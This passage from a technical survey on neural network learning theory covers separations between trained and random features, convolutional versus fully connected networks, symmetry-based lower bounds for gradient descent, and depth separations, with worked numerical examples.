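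No neuron chooses its examples deliberately. The noise has to pick out the right ones by chance, so the network needs enough neurons for some to be lucky. A larger r requires fewer examples but a polynomial of higher degree. The costs balance at r ≈ m^(4/3), where both exponents are about m^(2/3). The total running time is

exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))),

compared with a dimension complexity of at least 2^(cm).

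The gap is superpolynomial in the running time but not exponential. If the network learns the class in time R, fixed features need a dimension of at least R^(c′(log R)^(1/3)) for some constant c′ > 0. With all constants set to 1 and ε = 0.1, the time bound drops below the dimension bound only once m reaches about 3 × 10⁸, which means more than 10²⁵ input bits.

The algorithm relies on three unusual ingredients: a block structure that specifies which bits belong together, injected noise that selects the examples, and a single sign SGD step that gives every selected literal the same weight. An ordinary gradient step would give larger weights to literals that appear in more of the examples, and at a normal step size the changes would be exponentially small. Some gradient entries must also be exactly zero for the counters to work, so the small errors a statistical-query oracle may add would break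 the counters. Barzilai leaves open whether SGD without injected noise can achieve a similar separation.

### Approximating most targets

Dimension complexity requires fixed features to fit every target without error. Fixed features do much better if they may fail on a few targets and make a few errors on the rest. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* considers any class that mini-batch SGD learns on every distribution, provided that the gradients have limited precision and the batches are large enough. It proves that, for any prior distribution over the targets, polynomially many random features approximate all but a small fraction of them.

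The proof starts with a weak predictor built from a random target g, drawn from the prior, and one labelled example x. For a new input z, it predicts g(z) if g labels x correctly, and the opposite if not. When the statistical-query dimension D of the class is small, this predictor beats guessing by at least about 1/D⁸. Boosting then combines many such predictors into an accurate one. The resulting bound on the number of features is about D²⁴, which is polynomial in D but about 10⁷² for D = 1,000.

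This theorem also applies to Patel's class. His algorithm learns the class with about 2^(m^(2/3)) queries, so D and the number of random features needed to approximate most of the targets are both at most roughly a fixed power of that number. Barzilai therefore proved an advantage for trained features only over fixed features that must represent every target exactly. Exact representation can require far more features than approximating most targets. *The Power of Random Features* also gives a class of targets on d bits whose dimension complexity is exponential in d^(1/4), although for any prior the number of random features needed to approximate most of its targets does not grow with d.

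## Convolutional against fully connected networks

Parities of k unknown bits are hard to learn because there are C(d, k) possible subsets. If the k bits are adjacent, only d − k + 1 subsets are possible. A network can exploit this if each neuron receives only a short stretch of the input.

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, use layers that apply small sets of weights, called filters, to the input. Each filter is applied to every window of k neighbouring inputs. A convolutional layer is local, because each neuron receives one window, and it shares weights, because the same filter is used for all windows. In a fully connected layer, each neuron receives all d inputs and has its own weights.

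A wide enough fully connected network can compute everything a convolutional one can, by copying the filters and setting all other weights to zero. The advantage of convolution must therefore come from training. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2020), in *Computational Separation Between Convolutional and Fully-Connected Networks*, argue that locality is the main reason. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, convolutional networks were more accurate than fully connected ones at every number of parameters. Having fewer parameters therefore does not explain the advantage.

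Their theorems concern k-patterns, which are targets whose label, +1 or −1, depends only on k consecutive bits at an unknown position. The label can be any function of those bits, including their parity.

### Random filters that detect strings

The convolutional network in the theorem has one hidden layer with q filters and an output layer with a separate weight for each filter at each position. Each filter weight starts at +1/k or −1/k at random, and the constant in each neuron is 1/k − 1.

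If the signs in a window match the signs of the filter, the weighted sum is 1, and a ReLU neuron outputs 1/k. A single mismatch lowers the sum by 2/k, which makes the neuron's input negative and its output zero. Each filter therefore detects one of the 2^k possible strings. With more than 2^(k+3) ln(2^k/δ) filters, every string has several detectors, except with probability δ. For k = 7 and δ = 0.01, that is about 9,700 filters.

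The task is now linear, because the output weights can equal the label of each string at the right position and zero elsewhere. For d = 100 and k = 7 there are 94 positions and 128 strings, so 12,032 fixed features are enough to represent every 7-pattern. Unlike the separations between trained and fixed features, this separation between convolutional and fully connected networks doesn't depend on the hidden layer learning anything, because the convolutional architecture provides better fixed features.

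Gradient descent trains both layers, so the proof must also show that the filters keep working as detectors. With a step size of √d/(T√q) for T steps, all the filter weights together move a distance of at most about d²√k/√q, which shrinks as the network gets wider. With the filters almost fixed, the hinge loss is a convex function of the output weights, and a standard theorem guarantees that gradient descent does nearly as well as the best output weights. The average loss over the T steps is at most

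2cd²k²2^k/q + 2(2^k k)²/√(qd) + c²d^1.5 √q/T,

where c is a bound on the activation function's output. The first term comes from the movement of the filters, the second from the size of the output weights needed, and the third from the size of the gradients.

If k is about log₂ d, then 2^k is about d. For every input distribution, reaching a loss of ε then takes about d³/ε² filters and as many steps, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100, k = 7 and c = 1, the 9,700 filters make the task linear, but lowering the bound on the loss to 0.2 takes about 2.6 × 10¹² filters and 1.6 × 10¹⁰ steps.

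### Why neighbouring bits don't help a fully connected network

For the lower bound, the inputs are uniformly random and the target is the parity of k consecutive bits. Reordering the input bits does not change the distribution of the fully connected network's starting weights, so, as before, all parities of k bits are equally hard for it to learn, including those of consecutive bits.

The proof turns this into a bound on the first gradient. For a neuron with output weight u, the gradient entry for input j is

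−u E[xⱼ σ′(w·x + b) χ_S(x)],

where u and σ′ are at most 1 in size. Reordering the other inputs moves S to a different subset but leaves the average squared entry unchanged. If j is outside S, there are C(d − 1, k) such subsets, and if it is in S, there are C(d − 1, k − 1). By Parseval's identity, the squared entries for all these subsets sum to at most 1, so the average is at most one over their number. The d − k inputs outside S then contribute at most d/C(d, k) in total, and so do the k inputs in S. The mean squared gradient of the neuron's input weights is therefore at most

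2d/C(d, k).

For d = 100 and k = 7, this is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. A typical entry has size 10⁻⁵ or less, and estimating it takes roughly eight billion examples.

The published theorem gives a slightly smaller bound, d times the smaller of 1/C(d − 1, k) and 1/C(d − 1, k − 1), but its proof supports only the larger of the two for inputs in S. In the example, the theorem gives 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, about half of what its proof establishes. The stated bound is still correct. All the entries of a neuron involve the same function σ′(w·x + b), so applying Parseval's identity to them jointly gives at most d/C(d, k), which in the example is 6.2 × 10⁻⁹.

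The gap grows quickly with d. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, a filter has to distinguish 1,024 strings, while there are about 2.6 × 10²³ subsets of ten bits. With k = log₂ d, the gap is on the order of d^(log d), which is superpolynomial but not exponential in d. This argument would not give an exponential separation for longer patterns, because the convolutional network needs more than 2^k filters.

The lower bound's weakest point is that it covers only the gradient at the start of training. Small gradients at the start do not rule out later progress, as the long plateaus in the experiments of Barak and colleagues showed. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, that the argument concerns machines of finite precision and does not establish a lower bound for fully connected networks.

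### Sequences of handwritten digits

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz tested the prediction on rows of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The label was the parity of the three digits in the middle of the row. They trained three networks, each with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons, for 30 epochs:

- a fully connected network;
- a convolutional network whose filters each covered three digits;
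- a locally connected network, which has the same windows but separate weights for each window.

Both local networks did well at every row length. The fully connected network got worse as the rows grew longer, and at 19 digits it did no better than chance within the 30 epochs.

The locally connected network did clearly better than the convolutional one. The theory predicts that it should do at least as well, because the proof for k-patterns never uses weight sharing. The pattern stays in one place, so a network gains nothing from being able to detect it elsewhere.

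In another experiment, the label was the parity of the first, middle and last digits. For short rows, the fully connected network now did much better than the local ones, because no filter covered all three digits. For long rows, all three networks did poorly.

### When the order of the bits is unknown

A convolutional network loses its advantage if someone shuffles the input bits in a fixed but unknown way. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue that no automated architecture search can recover it. A k-pattern in an unknown order is a k-junta, meaning a function of k arbitrary bits. A search procedure that found the right architecture in polynomial time would therefore solve the junta problem, which has no known polynomial-time algorithm when k = log d. A lower bound rules out any polynomial-time statistical-query algorithm for this case.

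Trying every subset of k bits takes time d^(O(k)). For uniform inputs, the fastest known algorithm, by Gregory Valiant, takes about d^(0.6k) steps, according to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). For d = 100 and k = 7, that is about 2.5 × 10⁸ steps, ignoring constants, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁰ subsets. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) lists finding an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than linearly in k as a major open problem.

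*Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) proves that no polynomial-time algorithm learns all juntas of slightly more than log log d bits on every input distribution, assuming that no subexponential algorithm solves learning with errors. Much of modern cryptography relies on the difficulty of this problem, which concerns noisy linear equations. Patterns of log d bits are far above the log log d threshold.

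The hardness applies to general functions of k bits, but Gaussian elimination can still find a parity whatever order the bits are in. It also requires inputs that reveal nothing about their order, such as uniform bits. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, so a learner could probably work out much of the original order from unlabelled images.

### Symmetry as a source of hardness

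Abbe and Boix-Adserà extend the symmetry argument from the first gradient to the whole training run. If training treats all orderings of the inputs alike and learns a target f, it must learn every reordered version of f equally well. They measure how different these versions are. For a group of transformations g of the input, the alignment of f is the largest possible value of

E_g[ E_x[f(g(x)) h(x)]² ]

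over all functions h with mean square 1. A small alignment means that no single function correlates with more than a few versions of f. For reorderings of the input and the parity of k bits, the alignment is exactly 1/C(d, k).

Their theorem covers gradient descent with Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ in each step, which clips the network's gradients to length R. It requires an input distribution that the transformations leave unchanged. If the alignment is A, then after T steps of size η, the probability that the squared loss is at least ε below that of the zero predictor is at most

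ηR√(TA)/(2τ) + A/ε.

For d = 100, k = 7 and ηR = τ, an even chance of noticeable progress requires at least about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ steps. If the noise is a thousand times weaker, the minimum falls to about 16,000 steps. But as d grows, with k = log₂ d, no polynomial number of steps is enough if ηR/τ is also polynomial in d. This supplies the lower bound that Lahoti and colleagues found missing. It holds for fully connected networks of any depth, but only for noisy training.

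Symmetry also determines which targets a fully connected network can learn at all. Suppose the inputs are uniform bits and the starting weights are independent and symmetric around zero. Abbe and Boix-Adserà prove that noisy gradient descent can then do noticeably better than predicting zero if and only if the target has a noticeable Fourier coefficient on a set that contains, or leaves out, at most a constant number of bits. One hidden layer is enough in all these cases, so extra depth doesn't enlarge this class of targets. The parity of log₂ d neighbouring bits is not in the class.

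The same method gives a lower bound for staircase targets. When the step size, clipping radius and noise are fixed, noisy gradient descent needs at least about d^L steps to reach a small error on a target with leap L. Unlike the merged-staircase theorem, this bound holds for any network whose training does not depend on the order of the inputs, including deep networks with skip connections, which pass the input directly to later layers.

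Symmetry does not explain every failure. It gives no bound for the full parity, so Abbe and Boix-Adserà left that case open, and the later proofs used other methods.

Pozdnyakov (2026), in *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, applies the alignment bound to the Möbius function. This function is 0 for numbers divisible by a square larger than 1, and otherwise +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. The network receives either the digits of a number in a prime base or its remainders modulo many primes, with each digit or remainder encoded as a point on a circle. Rotating these circles leaves the training of a fully connected network with Gaussian starting weights unchanged. The alignment is then the largest squared Fourier coefficient of the Möbius function, and results from number theory bound it from above.

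With polynomially many steps and polynomial precision, the chance of noticeably beating the zero predictor shrinks faster than any power of d. Earlier experiments by David Lowry-Duda with transformers are consistent with this, although the theorem does not cover transformers. The transformers learned something from the remainders about which numbers have a square factor, but hardly anything about the sign. Pozdnyakov notes that the theorem would not apply to a different encoding, or to a network whose training is not symmetric under these rotations, but doesn't expect any method to learn the function meaningfully.

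### How many examples each architecture needs

Symmetry also raises the number of examples that a fully connected network needs, however long it trains. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient Than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) start from the fact that rotating the data makes no difference to training a fully connected network by SGD from Gaussian weights. The network uses its input only through the products w·x, which stay the same when w and x are rotated together, and rotating the Gaussian initial weights does not change their distribution.

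The main example has d independent Gaussian inputs. The label records whether the first half of the inputs has a larger sum of squares than the second half. A suitable convolutional network needs only a constant number of examples, because it can compute the two sums with a fixed filter and then fit a few output weights. A method whose predictions don't change when the training and test inputs are rotated together needs at least on the order of d² examples.

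The proof counts bits of information. Rotating the data turns the target into other targets, and about 2^(cd²) of these, for some constant c, differ from each other on a substantial fraction of inputs. The learner must be able to find each of them. The inputs have the same distribution for every target, so only the labels carry information about the target, at most one bit each.

Adaptive optimisers such as Adam scale each weight's step separately, so they depend on the coordinate system and this bound does not apply to them. However, the order of the input coordinates still makes no difference to how they learn. Li and colleagues therefore give another task, in which each input is a line of black pixels with two white ones, either adjacent or with one black pixel between them. Any learner that ignores the order needs at least d/10 examples to reach 25% error. With about nine examples, a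 convolutional network that fits its training data has a 99% probability of making no errors.

Convolutional networks were consistently more accurate than fully connected ones at comparing sums of squares on 32 × 32 colour images, where the label was which of two colour channels had the larger norm. This held for both random noise and CIFAR-10 photographs.

These gaps are polynomial. They explain why convolutional networks need fewer examples, but a fully connected network with d² examples could still learn quickly.

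Lahoti and colleagues separate the effects of locality and weight sharing, using a task closer to image recognition than a k-pattern. An input consists of P patches of m numbers each. One randomly chosen patch contains an unknown signal, with its sign given by the label, plus noise. The other patches contain only noise. If the noise has variance 1, the numbers of examples, up to constants and logarithms, are:

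| Network | Examples | P = 20, m = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least P²m | 40,000 |
| Locally connected | at least Pm | 2,000 |
| Convolutional | P + m are enough | 120 |

The fully connected network has to learn where the patches are and learn the signal separately in each. The locally connected network has the patch locations built in but still learns the signal separately in each patch. The convolutional network also has the locations built in, and because it shares weights across patches, it can combine the examples from all positions. The lower bounds hold for every training method with the relevant symmetry. The upper bound is for a two-step version of gradient descent with an activation function that filters out noise.

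*The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (Mori and Weber, 2026) gives an exact analysis of SGD on fresh Gaussian examples labeled by a convolutional network with one filter. For large m and independent positions, convolutional and locally connected networks pass through the same stages of training, but the locally connected one takes exactly P times as many steps because it lacks weight sharing. If the filter being trained is wider than the one that generated the labels, training needs about m log m examples instead of about m.

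When positions are correlated and labels are noisy, the convolutional network ends with a larger error than the locally connected one at equal step sizes, and the difference grows with the correlation. With the step size tuned to the length of the run, the locally connected network is better in short runs and the convolutional one in long runs. Positions in natural images are strongly correlated, so the factor P may overstate the benefit of weight sharing in practice.

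### The right symmetry is not enough

A convolutional network can have the same symmetry as its task. For example, if shifting the input never changes the label, sharing weights and adding up the outputs at all positions builds that symmetry into the network. *On the hardness of learning under symmetries* shows that many symmetric targets remain hard for gradient descent even when the network has the symmetry built in.

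Some ±1-valued functions of d bits don't change when the bits are shifted in a circle. Each string has at most d shifted versions, so a learner of this class must still determine the labels of at least 2^d/d sets of strings. With tolerance τ, this takes at least τ²2^(d−1)/d statistical queries, or about 10¹¹ for d = 50 and τ = 0.1. Invariance under all reorderings helps far more. The function then depends only on the number of +1s, and the lower bound drops to about √d. *On Quantum Learning Advantage Under Symmetries* (2026) finds that, for most commonly studied symmetry groups, the lower bounds are the same up to constant factors for learners that make quantum statistical queries.

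Most of those functions are too complicated for a small network to represent, so they might be hard to learn because of their complexity. The paper on hardness under symmetries therefore also proves lower bounds for targets that small symmetric networks can represent. One family is convolutional networks with a single hidden layer, a number of filters proportional to the input size n, and Gaussian inputs. Learning them from correlational queries takes either exponentially many queries or exponentially fine precision, where the exponent is some power of n. The symmetry reduces the number of queries only by a factor of about n². Another family is graph neural networks, which ignore the order of a graph's nodes. The hard targets there are parities of the numbers of nodes with particular degrees, where a node's degree is its number of connections.

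Small experiments were consistent with these results. A convolutional network fitted 500 training examples with 50 inputs each but did not predict the outputs for new ones. A graph network could not even fit its 225 training graphs of 15 nodes. These training sets were too small to show whether the networks lacked data or training was too slow.

For some symmetric targets, the difficulty is specific to gradient descent with the squared loss. Suppose the target is a polynomial with few terms in the absolute values of n inputs, so changing an input's sign has no effect. If its degree is about log n, an algorithm limited to correlational queries needs superpolynomially many of them to find the right terms. An algorithm that can also query other statistics of the labels, such as averages involving their squares, builds each term one variable at a time, using only about n² log n queries per term.

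## Deep against shallow networks

Some functions that a deep network can compute with few neurons would require exponentially many in a shallow one. However, gradient descent does not necessarily find the deep solution, and it provably cannot learn some of the functions that benefit most from depth, even on a deep network. The results showing that trained deep networks outperform shallow ones use less extreme target functions, which shallow networks can approximate slightly but not well.

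### What extra layers can represent

The standard example is the tent map t(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − ½), where σ is the ReLU. As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying t to its own output gives two tents, and each further application doubles the number. After k applications the graph has 2^k straight pieces, and a network with k hidden layers of two neurons each can compute it. A single hidden layer of m neurons produces at most m + 1 pieces, because each neuron adds at most one bend. For k = 50, a single hidden layer would need about 10¹⁵ neurons to compute the same function, while the deep network has 100.

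A network with L hidden layers of m neurons has at most about (2m)^L pieces, so m must be about 2^(L−1) to match L² applications of the tent map. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that networks with about k layers need on the order of 2^k neurons to approximate some networks with about k³ layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents a version in which the deep network has on the order of L² layers and neurons, and every ReLU network with at most L layers and 2^L neurons approximates it with an error of at least 1/32.

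In *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Eldan and Shamir (2016) constructed a function of d inputs that a small network with two hidden layers can express, but that a network with one hidden layer cannot approximate beyond a constant accuracy unless its width is exponential in d. The function depends approximately on only the length ‖x‖ of the input. In a network with two hidden layers, the first can approximate the squares of the individual inputs, which sum to ‖x‖², and the second can then apply any function to that sum. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron varies in only one direction, and polynomially many such neurons cannot reproduce a function that oscillates in every direction.

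In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran (2026) extended the result to every fixed depth. For any number h of hidden layers, there is a function of d inputs that a network with h + 1 hidden layers and a width of order d⁴ can compute exactly. Any network with h hidden layers and a width up to 2^d/(2dh) has a squared error of at least 1/24 on that function. For d = 50 and h = 2, that width limit is about 5.6 × 10¹² neurons. Before this, nobody had proved an exponential gap between two fixed depths unless the shallower network had only one hidden layer.

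The proof makes copies of a hard function. One extra layer can map each of 2^d tiny cubes onto the same large cube, so the function after that layer appears 2^d times in the input space. Safran positions the cubes so that no hyperplane crosses more than d of them. Each ReLU neuron in the first layer of a shallower network bends along one hyperplane, so w such neurons bend in at most wd cubes. In every other cube the first layer is linear and merges with the second, so a network with one fewer layer has to fit a copy of the hard function. Repeating the argument removes one layer at a time until a linear function has to fit a single tent, which gives a squared error of at least 1/12. At the stated width, the cubes that the neurons cross reduce this bound by at most half.

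The construction needs inputs exponentially far from the origin or, after rescaling, a function that is exponentially steep, like the repeated tent map. When the shallower network has three or more hidden layers, proving a depth hierarchy without such distant inputs or steep functions would settle long-open problems about circuits of threshold gates.

Parkinson, Ongie and colleagues (2024), in *Depth Separation in Norm-Bounded Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, limited the sum of the squared weights instead of the width. Under this limit, some functions can be learned from polynomially many examples with two hidden layers but need exponentially many with one, and the reverse never happens. The result concerns the number of examples, not the training time, which extra depth can increase.

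### Too steep for the deep network as well

*The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2021) shows that gradient descent fails to learn the most extreme of these functions. The paper turns the repeated tent map into a classification target whose label alternates between +1 and −1 on 2ⁿ strips of equal width. A network with n layers can represent this target. But when n = 400 and the trained network has 20 layers of 1,000 neurons, its hinge loss stays within 2^(−160) of 1, the loss of a network that always outputs zero.

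Training fails at the start because the gradient is nearly zero. As with parities, while the outputs are small, each gradient entry is minus the correlation between the label and g(x), the derivative of the network's output with respect to that parameter. With smooth activations and standard starting weights, g changes with x at a rate of at most some number L. On two neighbouring strips, g has nearly the same values and the labels are opposite, so their contributions almost cancel. The correlation is at most L/2^(n+1), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for L = 1 and n = 50.

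Malach and colleagues' theorem covers any target that networks with two hidden layers cannot approximate even weakly, meaning that none of them gets noticeably below a loss of 1. The proof is by contradiction. With enough neurons, two hidden layers can approximate any gradually varying function, including g. If g had a noticeable correlation with the target, its shallow copy would have one too, and a scaled-down version of that copy would beat the zero predictor. So every gradient entry must be tiny at the starting weights. Tiny gradients hardly move the weights, the same bound applies to the next step, and the loss stays almost where it began. Let α be a number such that no network with two hidden layers of width 2dα^d gets the loss below 1 − 1/α. After T + 1 steps of size at most 1, a network with p parameters has lowered its loss by at most

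21L²C²√(dp)·T²/α,

where C bounds the target's size. With one input, a million parameters, 10,000 steps, L = C = 1 and α = 10³⁰, that is 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

The theorem assumes population gradients and smooth activations. It cannot extend to SGD on single examples without further assumptions, because Abbe and Sandon's purpose-built networks, trained that way, can learn anything that is efficiently learnable. The width 2dα^d is exponential in the number of inputs, so the theorem is mainly useful when there are few inputs and only the depth grows.

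For targets on many bits, Malach and colleagues prove that an efficient statistical-query algorithm can do slightly better than guessing on a class of targets if and only if polynomially many fixed features can. In one class where neither can, each input is a pair of n-bit strings x and z, and the label is the parity of the number of positions, within an unknown set, where both strings have a −1. A network with two hidden layers of polynomial width can represent every such target. When the set is large, a network with one hidden layer of polynomial width cannot approximate the target even weakly, and no efficient statistical-query algorithm learns the class.

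So depth can help training only where simpler predictors can already partly approximate the target function. Eldan and Shamir's function seems to meet this condition, since a network with one hidden layer appears able to approximate it roughly. Malach and colleagues left open whether a deeper network could learn such functions to high accuracy.

### A ball and a cone

In *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks*, Safran and Lee (2021) answered this for a closely related target, the indicator of a ball. This function is 1 if ‖x‖ is at most λ and 0 otherwise, for some radius λ between 1 and 2.

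Their stronger network has one hidden layer with fixed random weights, followed by an output neuron that clips its weighted sum to the range from 0 to 1. Gradient descent trains only the output neuron. If the weighted sum is above 1 inside the ball and below 0 outside, clipping makes the prediction exact, so the random neurons only need to roughly approximate a function of ‖x‖. For a broad class of input distributions that look the same in every direction, Safran and Lee prove that good output weights exist near the starting point and that gradient descent reaches any chosen error in polynomial time.

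Without the clipping, the hidden neurons have to produce the sharp edge themselves. For one heavy-tailed distribution, every network of this kind with fewer than exponentially many neurons has a squared error of at least a constant times 1/d⁴, whatever the training method. This bound is weak for large d, because an error slightly above 1/d⁴ may be good enough. Safran and Lee therefore prove a second bound for inputs that are the sum of two random unit vectors, which applies only to gradient descent with a stable step size. When d is large, reaching a squared error ε below 1/400 takes time at least about (d√ε)^(c/√ε) for a constant c. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, and becomes superpolynomial only if the required error shrinks as d grows.

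The guarantee for the stronger network is also far from practical, because it requires at least 12,000⁴ neurons (about 2 × 10¹⁶) and more than 10⁵² examples, however small d is.

In *Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (2023), Ren, Zhou and Ge proved a separation in which both layers change during training. The target is the cone ReLU(1 − ‖x‖), which is 1 at the origin and falls to 0 at distance 1. The first part of their network reduces the input to a single number F(x), the average of ‖w‖σ(w·x) over its neurons, and the second part applies a few more ReLU neurons to F(x). If the weight vectors w point evenly in all directions, F(x) is proportional to ‖x‖. Training then has to find the right scale and the cone's shape.

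With finitely many neurons the directions are never perfectly even, and small errors in F could grow exponentially during training. Ren and colleagues control these errors by splitting the loss into the error that would remain if F(x) were exactly proportional to ‖x‖ and a term that measures how far F(x) deviates from that. The gradients of the two terms barely interfere, so training reduces both together. The loss reaches ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε, with polynomially many neurons in the first part of the network and a constant number in the second. A network with one hidden layer of polynomial width cannot approximate the cone to error ε under the same distribution, at least once ε is of order 1/d⁶.

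The proof uses gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps on the population loss. It clips the gradients, which would otherwise be undefined because inputs with very large norm are too common. The network's structure closely fits the task, since the target depends on one number and the network passes everything through one number.

### Finding a hidden quadratic feature

For the ball and the cone, the useful feature is the length of the input, which random neurons already capture before training begins. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) studies targets whose feature the network must learn during training. The target is g(xᵀAx), where the d × d matrix A and the function g are unknown, and x is a random point on a sphere of radius √d.

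Their network has two hidden layers. The first keeps its random weights, the second takes a single gradient step, and gradient descent then fits the output weights. After that one step, every neuron in the second layer receives the same function of the input, up to sign and a constant. This function is a smoothed version of the target,

φ(x′) ∝ E[f(x)K(x, x′)],

where K(x, x′) is the average of σ(v·x)σ(v·x′) over the random first-layer weights v.

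The smoothing shrinks the degree-k part of f by a factor of about d^k. The target is even and has mean zero, so the quadratic part dominates φ, and the degree-four part is smaller by a factor of about d². If no single eigenvalue of A dominates, xᵀAx is approximately Gaussian, and the quadratic part of f is then nearly proportional to xᵀAx. The output layer only has to fit the one-variable function g.

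This takes about d⁴ examples, or d² if the activation in the first layer has no constant or linear component. Networks in the kernel regime need about d^(2p) examples when g is a polynomial of degree p. For d = 100 and p = 4, they need about 10¹⁶ examples, compared with 10⁸ or 10⁴.

To show a gap between the two depths, Nichani and colleagues take g to be the ReLU and give A equally many eigenvalues of 1/√d and −1/√d. The target then depends on how much larger the part of x in an unknown subspace of dimension d/2 is than the rest. With two hidden layers, gradient descent reaches an error of about d^(−1/6) in polynomial time. With one hidden layer, reaching that error requires either a width or a weight of size exp(d^δ) for some δ > 0. Gradient descent with a stable step size cannot produce such a large weight in polynomial time, so it cannot train a one-hidden-layer network of polynomial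 width to that error in polynomial time.

Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, study a target that projects a d-dimensional Gaussian input onto √d unknown directions, adds up a cubic polynomial of each projection, and applies tanh to the sum. Kernel methods need about d² examples to do better than chance. A network with one hidden layer can find the √d directions from about d^1.5 examples. That is also enough to fit the target's cubic part, because a cubic polynomial in √d variables has about d^1.5 coefficients. But the next term of the tanh has degree six and would take about d³ examples. A second hidden layer can learn the sum itself, which leaves only a function of one variable to fit, so about d^1.5 examples are enough for the whole target. For d = 10,000, this means a million examples instead of 10¹².

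Depth gives a polynomial advantage here. Dandi and colleagues prove the guarantee for two hidden layers, trained one after the other with a specially scaled gradient step for the second, but give only a heuristic argument for the limit on one hidden layer. In simulations with ordinary gradient descent, two hidden layers trained one at a time started to learn at about d^1.5 examples and reached a lower error than the best possible with one hidden layer. The same mechanism seemed to operate in simulations that trained all layers together by standard backpropagation.

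### The deep quadratic function

All of these training results compare one hidden layer with two. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* compares networks of any constant depth with networks whose depth grows like log d. Its target is the deep quadratic function, defined on d uniformly random bits, where d is a power of two. For d = 8 it is

f(x) = (1/√3) · [ ½(x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈) + (1/√2)(x₁x₂x₃x₄ + x₅x₆x₇x₈) + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈ ].

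The function f has three levels, with terms of two, four and eight bits. Each term is the product of two terms from the level below. The mean square of f is 1, and the coefficients give each level a third of it. The learner doesn't know which bits form pairs or which pairs form groups of four. For d = 8 there are 315 possible arrangements, and the number grows exponentially with d.

The deep network finds the terms level by level. Each layer receives the raw bits and the features that the previous layer kept, and forms all products of at most two of them. It then fits a weight for each product to the target and discards products whose weights are close to zero. For d = 8:

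- The first layer forms the 28 products of two bits. Four of them occur in f, each with coefficient 0.29. The others have zero correlation with f, so the layer discards them.
- The second layer can multiply the four pairs with each other. Of the six resulting products, x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈ have correlation 0.41 with f, and the other four have correlation zero.
- The third layer multiplies the two groups of four and finds the last term, with coefficient 0.58.

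In an ordinary staircase target, each new term can add a single bit. Here each new term combines two learned features, so the number of bits doubles with every layer. For d = 1,024, there are about 2.1 million products to search at a layer, while a direct search for a 512-bit term would have to cover more than 10³⁰⁶ subsets.

The training method, coordinate descent, starts with all weights at zero and adjusts one weight at a time by gradient descent on the squared loss, keeping the others fixed. Training the weights one at a time also removes duplicates. In the second layer, for instance, x₁x₂ is available both as a kept feature and as a product of two raw bits. Whichever is trained first takes the full coefficient, so the other has nothing left to fit and its weight stays at zero. Otherwise, copies would multiply from layer to layer and use up the available width.

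The theorem covers every target whose terms are products of a bounded number of shorter terms or single bits. The network size, running time and number of examples are polynomial in the number of terms, the depth, the inverse of the smallest coefficient, and d. For deep quadratic functions, the stated number of examples per layer grows roughly as d¹⁰, ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 1,024, d¹⁰ is about 10³⁰.

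### Why constant depth is not enough

A constant-depth network with smooth activations and modest weights behaves like a low-degree polynomial. A neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of random bits. If the weights are bounded, the sum almost always lies in a short interval, whose length grows only like a power of log d. On such an interval, a polynomial of similarly small degree closely approximates a smooth function like tanh. Replacing every activation with such a polynomial turns the network into one polynomial, whose degree is the product of the degrees used in the layers. With a constant number of layers, this product is still a power of log d, which is far below √d for large d.

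The proof also has to control the error on the rare inputs where some neuron leaves its interval, because a polynomial grows quickly outside the interval and later layers amplify the error. It sets the intervals layer by layer, starting from the output, and makes them wider in earlier layers, where the remaining polynomial has a higher degree.

In a deep quadratic function, the terms with at least √d bits account for at least a third of the mean square. A polynomial of degree below √d has zero correlation with all of these terms, so its mean squared error is at least 1/3. After allowing for the difference between the network and the polynomial that approximates it, the network's root-mean-square error is at least 1/4 for large d, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The argument fails when the number of layers grows like log d, because the polynomial's degree doubles in every layer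 and then reaches d.

### What the result assumes

The two halves of the theorem rest on several conditions:

- The input bits are independent and uniform.
- The shallow network has smooth activations such as tanh, softplus or GELU. ReLU does not qualify.
- The weight matrices of the shallow network have a bounded norm, meaning that they cannot lengthen a vector by more than a factor of d^c. For one hidden layer, c must be below 0.002.
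- Coordinate descent trains the deep network one layer at a time, on fresh examples for each layer. Multiplication of features is built into the layers, and so is the rule that keeps only the products with non-zero weights.

The theorem's bound on the weights matters most. A parity of k bits takes only k + 1 ReLU neurons, so a single hidden layer of about d log₂ d + d neurons computes a deep quadratic function exactly. For d = 1,024, that is 11,263 neurons. Softplus neurons can approximate this network if their weights are large enough. The theorem excludes such networks because their weights are too large. The neurons for the longest term alone form a matrix with a norm of about d.

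Standard random starting weights satisfy the bound on the weights with high probability if neighbouring layers have similar widths, but the theorem does not show that a shallow network's weights stay within that bound during training. In the separations of Safran and Lee and of Nichani and colleagues, the shallow network would need exponentially large weights, which gradient descent cannot reach in polynomial time. Here, polynomially large weights are enough for the lower bound to no longer apply, and the theorem does not show whether gradient descent could find them.

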